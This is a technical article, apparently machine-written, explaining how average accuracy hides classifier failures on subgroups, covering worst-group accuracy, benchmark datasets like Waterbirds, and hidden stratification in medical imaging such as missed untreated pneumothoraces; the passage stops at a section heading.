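# Distributionally robust optimisation and hidden stratification: how average accuracy conceals failure on subgroups

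## Average accuracy and accuracy on subgroups

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of training statistical models to perform well on the worst of several possible data distributions, whereas ordinary training aims for good performance on the one distribution that produced the training data. Machine learning researchers have adopted it largely because of a recurring fault in classifiers, the models that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. A classifier can label nearly all of its data correctly and still fail on a small part of it, because that part has little effect on average accuracy. Sometimes the developers know which part is at risk and have marked it in the data. Often nobody has marked it, a situation called hidden stratification.

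### Training for the average

A classifier has parameters θ, which are adjustable numbers also called weights. It receives an input x, such as a photograph, whose true label is y. The loss function ℓ(θ; (x, y)) is small when the model puts high probability on the correct label and large when it does not. Developers choose θ using training data. They then measure accuracy, the share of examples the model labels correctly, on unseen test data that normally come from the same source. They use a separate portion of the data, the validation data, to choose settings such as how long to train.

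The standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Average accuracy gives each of the n examples a weight of 1/n, whatever its kind, so a rare kind affects the average only in proportion to its number of examples.

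Many modern neural networks are overparameterised, meaning they are large enough to fit every training example perfectly. Regularisation is any measure that limits how closely a model fits its training data, and two kinds matter here. A weight penalty (also called an ℓ2 penalty) adds λ‖θ‖² to the training loss to discourage large weights, and a larger λ discourages them more strongly. Early stopping ends training after a small number of passes through the data, before the model fits it perfectly.

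### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose the data divide into groups, each a part of the data that shares some property. In most of the work on this problem a group is a combination of a label and an attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the data distribution as a mixture of group distributions in which group g has the share α_g, and the shares add up to one. Average accuracy then splits into a weighted sum:

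$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g \, \text{Acc}_g$$

Worst-group accuracy drops the weights and takes the minimum:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g$$

The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy. It is often small, but it need not be the smallest.

How badly can a group do behind a given average? The overall error rate is the weighted sum of the group error rates, and none of the terms is negative. One group's contribution therefore cannot exceed the total, which gives

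$$1 - \text{Acc}_g \le \frac{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{avg}}}{\alpha_g}$$

With an average accuracy of 97%, the right-hand side is 0.03 divided by the group's share of the data. For any group that makes up 3% of the data or less, this is at least one, so the model could be wrong on every member. For a group with a share of 3.8%, accuracy cannot fall below about 22%.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

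Much of the experimental work uses three datasets in the form introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each has a spurious attribute, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Researchers still use these datasets. For example, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) evaluates on two of them, Waterbirds and CelebA, and reports worst-group accuracy as the primary measure alongside average accuracy.

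Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The birds came from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, in which every photograph comes with the bird's species and exact outline, and the backgrounds came from Places, a collection of photographs for scene recognition. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) were labelled "waterbirds", and every other species was labelled "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and the remaining 5% of each appear on the other background. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that bears on the label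 in every group, and the background is the spurious attribute.

CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity faces annotated for many traits. The task is to tell blond hair from any other colour, and the spurious attribute is gender as the annotators recorded it. Hair colour and gender are strongly linked in the training set. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24.2% of the women in it are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men.

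MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and they often used a negation word when they needed a contradiction. The spurious attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis. Of the training pairs with such a word, 76.1% are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the pairs without one. The pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions are ordinary English. For example, the correct label for the premise "that's not too bad" and the hypothesis "it's better than nothing" is neutral.

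The negation words appear in about 7% of the training pairs, so this shortcut covers much less of the data than background or gender does in the image datasets. Yang and colleagues classify datasets by type of imbalance. They list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance (one value of the attribute is rare) and the two image datasets under spurious correlation. Results on MultiNLI may therefore differ from results on the image datasets for reasons unrelated to language.

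*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group. The shares in the table follow from those counts.

| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| | Total | 4,795 | | 5,794 |
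| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |
| | Total | 162,770 | | 19,962 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation word | 57,498 | 27.9% | 34,597 |
| | Contradiction, negation word | 11,158 | 5.4% | 6,655 |
| | Entailment, no negation word | 67,376 | 32.7% | 40,496 |
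| | Entailment, negation word | 1,521 | 0.7% | 886 |
| | Neutral, no negation word | 66,630 | 32.3% | 39,930 |
| | Neutral, negation word | 1,992 | 1.0% | 1,148 |
| | Total | 206,175 | | 123,712 |

In Waterbirds, landbirds are the common class and the 56 images are waterbirds on land, as Sagawa and colleagues state. Some later papers swap the two classes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water, and the table in Idrissi and colleagues contains the same swap. Some of the original bird labels also needed correcting, and even a few wrong labels would be a noticeable fraction of a group of 56. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original dataset and a "Corrected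 Waterbirds".

### What the shares do to the average

Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.17%. Suppose a model misclassifies 40% of them, about 22 images, and gets every other training image right. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, but the errors lower its average accuracy by only 0.40 × 1.17 = 0.47 percentage points, to 99.5%. If it misclassified all 56, its average accuracy would still be 98.8%.

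A classifier that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever the background was water and "landbird" whenever it was forest would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images and wrong on the other 240, for an average accuracy of 95.0%. Its accuracy would be zero on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. On CelebA, a model that never called a man blond but otherwise made no mistakes would score 99.1%. On MultiNLI, a model that answered "contradiction" whenever a negation word appeared, and was otherwise perfect, would score 98.3% but have zero accuracy on two of the six groups.

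These figures are all weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, and the choice of weights matters a great deal for Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues controlled how the images were put together, so they could place half of the test waterbirds and half of the test landbirds on each background. This gave them 642 test images of waterbirds on land, enough for a reasonably steady estimate, but it also made the group shares in the test set differ from those in the training set. To report an average that reflects the training distribution, they compute accuracy on each test group and weight the results by the groups' training shares. A classifier that uses only the background would score 95% on this weighted average but 50% on a plain average over the 5,794 test images, since it would get 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of them right. Readers therefore need to know which average each paper uses before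 comparing "average accuracy" on Waterbirds across papers.

Sagawa and colleagues could not generate more examples of the rare groups in CelebA and MultiNLI. They kept CelebA's official split, which has 180 blond men in the test set. At an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points for a group of that size, so a difference of two or three points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA is weak evidence that one method beats another. They discarded MultiNLI's official split because its test labels are not public, then pooled the available data and used 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They made the test set large to include more examples from the rare groups, and it contains 886 entailments with a negation word.

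### Two ways a training score misleads

The arithmetic applies to both the training set and the test set. A developer who uses high training accuracy to judge whether the model will correctly classify waterbirds on land can make two distinct mistakes.

The model may already be getting the group wrong in training. When Sagawa and colleagues used ERM with a strong weight penalty on Waterbirds, average training accuracy was 97.6% but worst-group training accuracy was 35.7%, which matches 20 correct out of the 56 waterbirds on land. Anyone with group labels can find this failure by computing training accuracy separately for each group. The failure comes from the objective, because when a model cannot fit every example, ERM favours errors where they add least to the average loss, which tends to be in a small group. The natural remedy is to change the objective, either by multiplying the loss on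 the small group by a larger weight or by minimising the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

The other possibility is that the model labels every training example correctly, in every group, and then fails on new members of one group. Here a breakdown of the training score by group is no help, because every entry reads 100%. The trouble sits in the group generalisation gap, the difference δ_g between test loss and training loss on group g:

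$$L^{\text{test}}_g = L^{\text{train}}_g + \delta_g$$

With ordinary settings instead of the strong penalty, ERM models on Waterbirds reached 100% accuracy on the worst group in training but only 60.0% at test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern in more recent experiments, where models often had perfect training accuracy on minority groups but consistently poor accuracy on them in validation and test data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, informally call this memorising, meaning that the model fits the few minority examples through patterns that do not carry over to new ones.

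A larger weight on the small group does little in this situation, because the group's training loss is already close to zero and the weighted loss remains so. Instead, δ_g has to shrink, for instance through stronger regularisation or more examples from the group. Checking whether it has shrunk requires enough held-out examples labelled as belonging to the group.

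## Hidden stratification: definition and clinical evidence

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI come with group labels, but most real data don't, and the people who collected the data may not know what the groups are. The best-known examples of such unlabelled groups come from medical imaging.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for data containing unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect model training, model performance and, most importantly, patient outcomes. They trace the problem to the schema, the set of labels that annotators can choose from. A schema may have a single label for lung cancer, although tumours can be solid or subsolid, and can be near the centre of the lung or at its edge. Without labels for subsolid tumours, nobody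 can compute the model's accuracy on them.

A superclass is a class that the model learns to predict, and a subclass is a distinct kind of case within it. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, where the subclasses are breeds. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but naming the breed takes more time and some specialist knowledge, so superclass labels are much easier to collect.

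Read literally, the 2019 definition of hidden stratification is broad, because it requires only unrecognised subsets that may matter, and almost any label covers some variety. Researchers mostly use the term more narrowly, for subclasses on which a model scores much lower than it does overall.

### Class imbalance, unfairness and changing data

Class imbalance means that one label is rare, as blond hair is in CelebA. Because the rare class still has a label, a developer can measure accuracy on it and give it more weight in training. A hidden subclass has no label of its own and need not be rare. In one of the clinical cases below, the subclass with the worst result is also the largest.

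Demographic unfairness usually concerns recorded attributes, such as sex or age, but it can still be easy to miss. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that gives a positive answer only to black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, half of each gender and half of each race get a positive answer, but no black women do. An auditor can find this by cross-tabulating the two recorded attributes, but can't do the same for subsolid tumours, which have no column in the data. Demographic groups can also be hidden in this way, as when a hospital does not record ethnicity.

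Data can also change after a model goes into use. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) describes population shifts, in which the patients change, and acquisition shifts, in which a hospital replaces or updates its scanners. Hidden stratification does not depend on such shifts and is present even in test data from the same source as the training data. But a shift can make it far more harmful if the new patients come mainly from the subclass that the model handles badly.

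### Why a model's errors cannot define a subclass

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. Its accuracy on the subset containing the other 50 is zero. If any subset could count as a subclass, every imperfect model would fail completely on at least one, and "hidden stratification" would no longer refer to a particular kind of fault.

Kearns and colleagues raise this problem for fairness, where any imperfect classifier could be called unfair to the people it misclassified. They describe this complaint as overfitting a fairness constraint. To avoid it, they fix the eligible subgroups beforehand, allowing only those that a function from a chosen class can pick out using the protected attributes. The class must have bounded VC dimension, which limits how many ways it can divide a set of points. With enough data, the error rates measured on all of these subgroups in a sample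 will then be close to the true rates. There is no such guarantee for the set of 50 errors. Nobody could say whether a new image belonged to that set until the model had classified it and someone had checked the answer.

Sohoni and colleagues likewise assume that subclasses are "meaningful" rather than arbitrary collections of examples, and they make this idea precise with a statistical model of how subclasses produce data. They consider it too pessimistic to require good performance on every possible subset.

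A subclass therefore needs a membership rule based on the case itself, such as whether a tube is visible on the X-ray, that a person could apply without seeing the model's answers. The idea for the rule may still come from looking at the errors. A radiologist who notices that many of the missed cases lack a tube can test this hypothesis by labelling every X-ray for tubes, whether the model got it right or wrong. Using fresh X-rays makes the test stricter, because a pattern found in one batch of errors may be partly coincidence. This risk grows with the number of patterns considered. Kearns and colleagues criticise an earlier auditing method because it searched all possible subgroups and so ran into a severe multiple-testing problem.

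### Three ways of looking for subclasses

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to measure hidden stratification. All three work on the test set, so nobody has to relabel a large training set.

In schema completion, experts write a fuller list of subclasses in advance and label the test data accordingly. A professional body could standardise the list, which would make developers' results comparable and help guide model design. But the method cannot reveal subclasses that the experts did not think of. Labelling every combination of diagnosis, appearance and patient characteristics is also slow or impossible, and the list can become out of date when a new treatment changes how the images look.

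In error auditing, a reviewer looks through the model's wrong answers for a recognisable kind of case that is more common there than among the right ones. This takes less labour, and it can reveal a subclass that nobody had listed. But the reviewer has to notice the pattern, and a rare subclass may contribute too few errors to form one, even if the model gets most of its members wrong.

Algorithmic measurement uses a program to search for subclasses, usually by clustering similar examples. If the model does worse on one cluster than on the superclass, a person examines the cluster to see what its members have in common. This method depends less on what one reviewer notices, but it works only if the important subclasses are separable in the features the program uses.

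Some clinically important differences between patients do not show up on an image, so all three methods miss them, and a model can pass every check of this kind and still fail some patients.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined an existing neural network for CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and saw that the pneumothoraces it missed were often in patients without a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one.

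The study measures performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The network gives each X-ray a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a positive. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, and the curve plots this exchange over all thresholds. Ignoring ties, the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case x⁺ scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case x⁻:

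$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.87 overall, close to the previously published figure for this kind of network, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

A drain shows that a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax. Patients with a drain are at much less risk and gain little from having it detected again. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so detection matters most for patients without a drain, on whom the network performs worst. In an emergency department screening new arrivals, few patients would have a drain yet, so 0.77 would be a better guide to performance than 0.87.

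If all three AUCs were calculated with the same negative cases, the overall AUC would be the average of the subclass AUCs weighted by their shares of the positives, which is 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91. A likely reason the reported figure is lower, at 0.87, is that each subclass AUC used only negatives that matched its positives in having or lacking a drain. The overall AUC would then also include comparisons between patients with an untreated pneumothorax and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, which a network that relies on drains would tend to get wrong.

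The drain is a spurious attribute, like the background in Waterbirds, but it may not account for the whole gap, because small untreated pneumothoraces are faint and radiologists often miss them too. The study also reports a positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) of 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. This is weaker evidence of a difference in skill, because positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is in each subset as well as on the network.

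### Hip fractures and limb X-rays

The other two clinical datasets already had labels for some subclasses, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could use schema completion. The first consists of pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. An existing network detected hip fractures on these X-rays with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 98.1% over 643 fractures, but only 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% on the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

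The network missed only about 12 fractures, of which about seven were cervical and about four were subtle, and a fracture can be both. With only 38 subtle cases, the true sensitivity for subtle fractures could plausibly lie between roughly 76% and 96%. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, in the longer version they presented at a 2020 conference under the same title, add that the AUCs for the hip subclasses did not differ significantly from the overall AUC. Sensitivity at the threshold in use did differ significantly, so a developer who compared only AUCs could have missed the differences.

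The second dataset, MURA, consists of upper-limb X-rays that radiologists had marked "normal" or "abnormal" during routine work. The superclass "abnormal" covers fractures, metal implants, bone tumours and degenerative joint disease. The researchers trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative disease.

Degenerative disease is the largest of the three labelled subclasses and metal the smallest, so rarity cannot explain this ordering. Metal is bright and sharply outlined on an X-ray, while degenerative changes are subtle. A radiologist who reviewed the cases also found that the original "abnormal" label had been given to 92% of the fractures but only 60% of the degenerative disease, so the network was trained on many examples in which such joints were labelled normal. The researchers suspect that radiologists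 leave out findings they consider unimportant. They also doubt that the failure would harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely unexpected or urgent.

The 2020 version also gives sensitivity at a specificity of 50% for all three datasets. This setting is very lenient, since the model wrongly flags half of the patients without the condition.

| Dataset | Cases | Share of positives | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
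|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-14, pneumothorax | All | 100% | 94% |
| | With drain | 80% | 99% |
| | Without drain | 20% | 85% |
| Adelaide, hip fracture | All | 100% | 100% |
| | Cervical | 13% | 100% |
| | Subtle | 6% | 95% |
| MURA, abnormal limb | All | 100% | 93% |
| | Metal implant | 11% | 100% |
| | Fracture | 30% | 89% |
| | Degenerative disease | 43% | 80% |

At this setting, the chest network still misses 15% of untreated pneumothoraces and 1% of treated ones, but the gap on cervical hip fractures disappears.

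### A controlled test on photographs

The clinical subclasses differ in several ways at once, including size, label quality and visibility, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. The 2020 version therefore adds experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs divided into 20 superclasses, each made up of five equally common subclasses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the superclass labels alone and used the subclass labels only to break down its accuracy. In some superclasses, accuracy on the worst subclass was more than 30 percentage points lower than on the superclass as a whole.

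Accuracy would vary somewhat between subclasses even if the subclasses were arbitrary, because each contains a limited number of test images. Randomly shuffling the subclass labels within each superclass reduced the variance in accuracy between subclasses by 66% on average. Chance could therefore account for about a third of the original variance, and the rest depended on what the images showed. The same control would be useful in any search for weak subclasses, because it shows how low the worst subset's accuracy would be by chance alone.

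They then changed the training data for two randomly chosen subclasses. In one experiment they removed 75% of the subclass's training images, and in the other they gave 25% of those images a wrong superclass label.

| Subclass | Accuracy on | Original training data | 75% of subclass removed | 25% of subclass mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Subclass | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| | Its superclass | 69% | 65% | 67% |
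| Mountain | Subclass | 90% | 71% | 73% |
| | Its superclass | 87% | 82% | 82% |

A developer looking only at the superclass would see a drop of two to five points, while the subclass lost five to 19. These results are the study's most direct evidence that scarcity and bad labels cause such failures, although they cover only two subclasses and one network.

### What clustering found

For algorithmic measurement, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried k-means, which divides points into k clusters by their distance from each cluster's centre. They clustered the test examples of one superclass, representing each example by the numbers that the network computes just before its final class probabilities. For each k from two to five, they took the two clusters of more than 100 examples whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. They used the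 error rates to choose between clusters, but not to assign examples to them.

The method worked well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It also had some success on CIFAR-100, where bears made up 36% of the high-error cluster for large carnivores and 6% of the low-error one. It failed on the limb X-rays. Metal implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%, so a person comparing the two clusters would have been unlikely to notice either subclass.

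The researchers already knew which subclasses to look for, and they measured success by counting the examples of those subclasses in each cluster. Somebody without that knowledge would have to notice from the high-error chest X-rays that the drains were missing. The researchers call the technique a first attempt, and later methods use better features and more elaborate clustering.

### A chest model trained on finer labels

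A finer label schema might prevent hidden stratification that comes from a coarse one. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray system trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. The test set held 2,557 examinations, of which 166 showed a simple pneumothorax, and 65 of those had no drain. The AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 without a drain, so the gap found in CXR-14 did not appear.

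The AUC fell most, to 0.968, for patients who were not upright when the X-ray was taken. The fall was still within the 0.05 margin that the study had set for a clinically significant difference. Patient position was also the only one of the study's four subgroup attributes that the developers had not labelled for training, which Seah and colleagues take as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help. However, a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down, which could also explain the fall.

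The company that sells the system funded the study and employed most of its authors, although Oakden-Rayner, a co-author, declared no interests. The test data came from the same population as the training data. The study did not include a version of the system trained without the finer labels, so it cannot separate the labels' effect from that of a generally stronger model. It does show that a system need not be poor at detecting untreated pneumothorax. Showing this required a breakdown by subgroup, because the overall AUC of 0.981 alone would have been no more informative about untreated cases than the 0.87 for CXR-14.

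### Subgroup results for medical devices

In a post for general readers on The Health Care Blog, Oakden-Rayner suggests that hidden stratification could explain why some systems do well in pre-clinical tests and then disappoint with patients. He and his colleagues argue that regulators should not approve a model unless it has been carefully tested for hidden stratification. Reviews published in 2025 and 2026 show that the public evidence on approved products rarely includes even the most basic breakdowns.

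Windecker and colleagues reviewed the documents for all 903 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by the end of August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, of which 145 (28.7%) had information on sex subgroups and 117 (23.2%) on age subgroups. A separate review, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, covers 168 devices from 2024 and found that 43.5% of the summaries reported the sex of study participants and 15.5% reported their race or ethnicity. Knowing who took part does not show how well a device worked for each group.

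Published validation studies of commercial radiology AI rarely report performance by demographic subgroup. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 such studies, covering 252 products. Although 392 described the patients by sex, age or ethnicity, only 77 (14%) gave both the size of a subgroup and the product's performance on it, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by subgroup, and manufacturer sponsorship made no detectable difference. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the package inserts of 20 radiology products approved in Japan. None gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity, and three gave it by the make of the scanner.

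A manufacturer may have calculated a figure that is missing from its public documents. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for FDA approval, so regulators may see results that hospitals do not. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, refers to subgroup analysis as a check against bias, according to a summary by the law firm Fenwick.

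Without subgroup results, a doctor can only calculate a lower limit on a product's performance for each subgroup. Walston and colleagues do this by applying the inequality from the previous section to sensitivity. One widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where women made up 47% of patients on average, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group making up 14% of patients, it could be as low as zero.

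These reviews focus on attributes that medical records normally contain, and they do not count how often studies report performance on clinical subclasses such as untreated pneumothorax. A demographic breakdown can miss failures on these subclasses. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined networks that classify small regions of mammograms. Architectural distortion, a possible sign of cancer in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Race and density were not significantly associated with missed abnormalities.

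Some recent studies do report clinical subclasses. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports results for 45,602 women by cancer type, grade and lesion size, as well as by demographics and X-ray manufacturer. It found no notable differences between screening with and without AI, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. For one manufacturer's machines, with 35 positive cases, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, also found no notable disparities, but was inconclusive for two groups with few positive cases.

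Small subgroups limit what a test set can reveal. Walston and colleagues calculate that estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 139 positive cases in each subgroup. By a similar standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined were probably too small to compare men with women. Rare clinical subclasses require even larger test sets. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the fractures in the Adelaide data, so a test set would need about 2,300 hip fractures to include 139 subtle ones. The hospital's test set contained less than a third of that number.

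## Why a model fails on a subgroup

A low score on a subclass does not show why the model fails there, and a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues began with four suspected causes: the subclass may be rare, its distinguishing features may be subtle, many of its labels may be wrong, or it may lack a spurious attribute that usually accompanies the label.

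Several of these causes often act together. Pneumothoraces with a chest drain had the spurious attribute, but the researchers also expected the network to do well on them because they were more common and had better labels. Rarity alone may not make a model fail. In the Adelaide hip data, subtrochanteric fractures (in the upper shaft of the thigh bone) made up only 5% of fractures, yet sensitivity for them was 95.7%, higher than for the more common cervical fractures. This is weak evidence at most, because there were only 29 subtrochanteric cases.

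### Hidden attributes behind the data

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, describe a simple process that can produce hidden subclasses. Each example begins as a list of k attributes, Z = (Z₁, …, Z_k), each equal to −1 or +1. For a photograph of a bird, one attribute could be the kind of bird and another the background. Each combination of values is a subclass.

The attributes then give rise to k numerical features V. Given the attributes, each feature follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the i-th feature depends only on the first i attributes. A fixed function g turns the features into the data X, such as the pixels of the photograph, and another function h gives the label:

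$$Z \;\rightarrow\; V \;\rightarrow\; X = g(V), \qquad Y = h(Z)$$

Developers see only the inputs X and the labels Y. The function h, which determines the label, may not depend on every attribute of an input. For example, the label "waterbird" does not depend on the background. Each attribute that does not affect the label splits the classes into unlabelled subclasses, but a classifier can still use it because it affects the pixels.

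### Inherent hardness

Some subclasses resemble the wrong superclass. Sohoni and colleagues mention cat breeds that look rather like dogs. They define the inherent hardness of a task as the lowest worst-subclass error that any available classifier can reach:

$$H(\mathcal{F}) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{c} \; \Pr\big(f(X) \neq Y \mid Z = c\big)$$

Here 𝓕 is the set of functions that the model can represent, and c runs over the subclasses. No training method can get below H, however many examples it uses.

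Suppose that some collapsed lungs look exactly like healthy lungs on an X-ray. A classifier that flags a share p of such images as collapsed correctly classifies a share p of these collapsed lungs and 1 − p of the healthy ones. One of these accuracies must be 50% or lower, so H is at least 50%. ERM would classify all of these lungs as healthy if healthy lungs were more common.

A subclass can also be learnable but harder to learn than others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) treats differences in complexity between groups as a separate cause from under-representation and spurious correlation. A model trained on equal numbers from each group can therefore still perform worse on some groups.

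### A rare subclass under ERM

Imbalance can cause failure even when a perfect classifier is available. Sohoni and colleagues show this in an example with two attributes and two features. The second attribute is the label, and the first splits each class into a common subclass and a rare one that makes up a fraction α of the class. Each subclass forms a round cloud of points with standard deviation α, so the clouds tighten as the rare subclasses get rarer.

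The table gives the centre of each cloud and the centre's distance from two decision boundaries, the lines where a classifier switches from one answer to the other. One boundary comes from ERM in the limit of small α, and the other from group DRO, which minimises the average loss of the worst group. A negative distance means the centre is on the wrong side of the boundary.

| Class | Subclass | Share of data | Centre | Distance, ERM | Distance, group DRO |
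|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Common | (1 − α)/2 | (4, 4) | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| +1 | Rare | α/2 | (−4, 2) | −1.4 | 2.9 |
| −1 | Rare | α/2 | (4, −2) | −1.4 | 2.9 |
| −1 | Common | (1 − α)/2 | (−4, −4) | 5.7 | 2.9 |

The two positive clouds lie in the upper half of the plane and the two negative clouds in the lower half. The common positive cloud is at the top right, and the common negative cloud is at the bottom left. The ERM boundary is the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, which runs from top left to bottom right and stays as far as possible from both common clouds. The rare positive cloud, at the upper left, lies just below this diagonal, so ERM misclassifies it. The group DRO boundary is the much flatter line x₂ = x₁/4, which has both positive clouds above it and both negative clouds below.

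The loss explains the difference. The classifier has weights w = (w₁, w₂) and answers +1 when w·x is positive. Its loss function is the logistic loss, and Sohoni and colleagues limit the length of w to a constant R. By symmetry it is enough to look at the positive class, where the average loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\log\!\big(1+e^{-w\cdot(4,4)}\big) + \alpha\log\!\big(1+e^{-w\cdot(-4,2)}\big) + O(\alpha)$$

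O(α) is a quantity at most a constant times α. As α goes to zero, only the first term remains, and it is smallest when w points at (4, 4), which gives the diagonal. The worst-subclass accuracy of ERM is therefore only O(α), while that of group DRO is 1 − O(α). Average accuracy goes to 100% for both, so ERM's failure on the worst subclass would not be visible from it.

Sohoni and colleagues call the limit on w a simplification that the proof doesn't need. But the failure depends on some such limit. Without one, a classifier could keep the flatter boundary and lengthen w until its loss was close to zero on all four clouds, whereas a boundary that misclassified the rare clouds would always have a loss of order α. Minimising the loss numerically for α = 1% puts the rare clouds on the wrong side when R is 0.5 and on the right side when R is 1. The example therefore resembles ERM with a strong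 weight penalty on Waterbirds, where the model failed even on training images of waterbirds on land, rather than an overparameterised network that fails only on new examples.

### How rarity and spurious attributes reinforce each other

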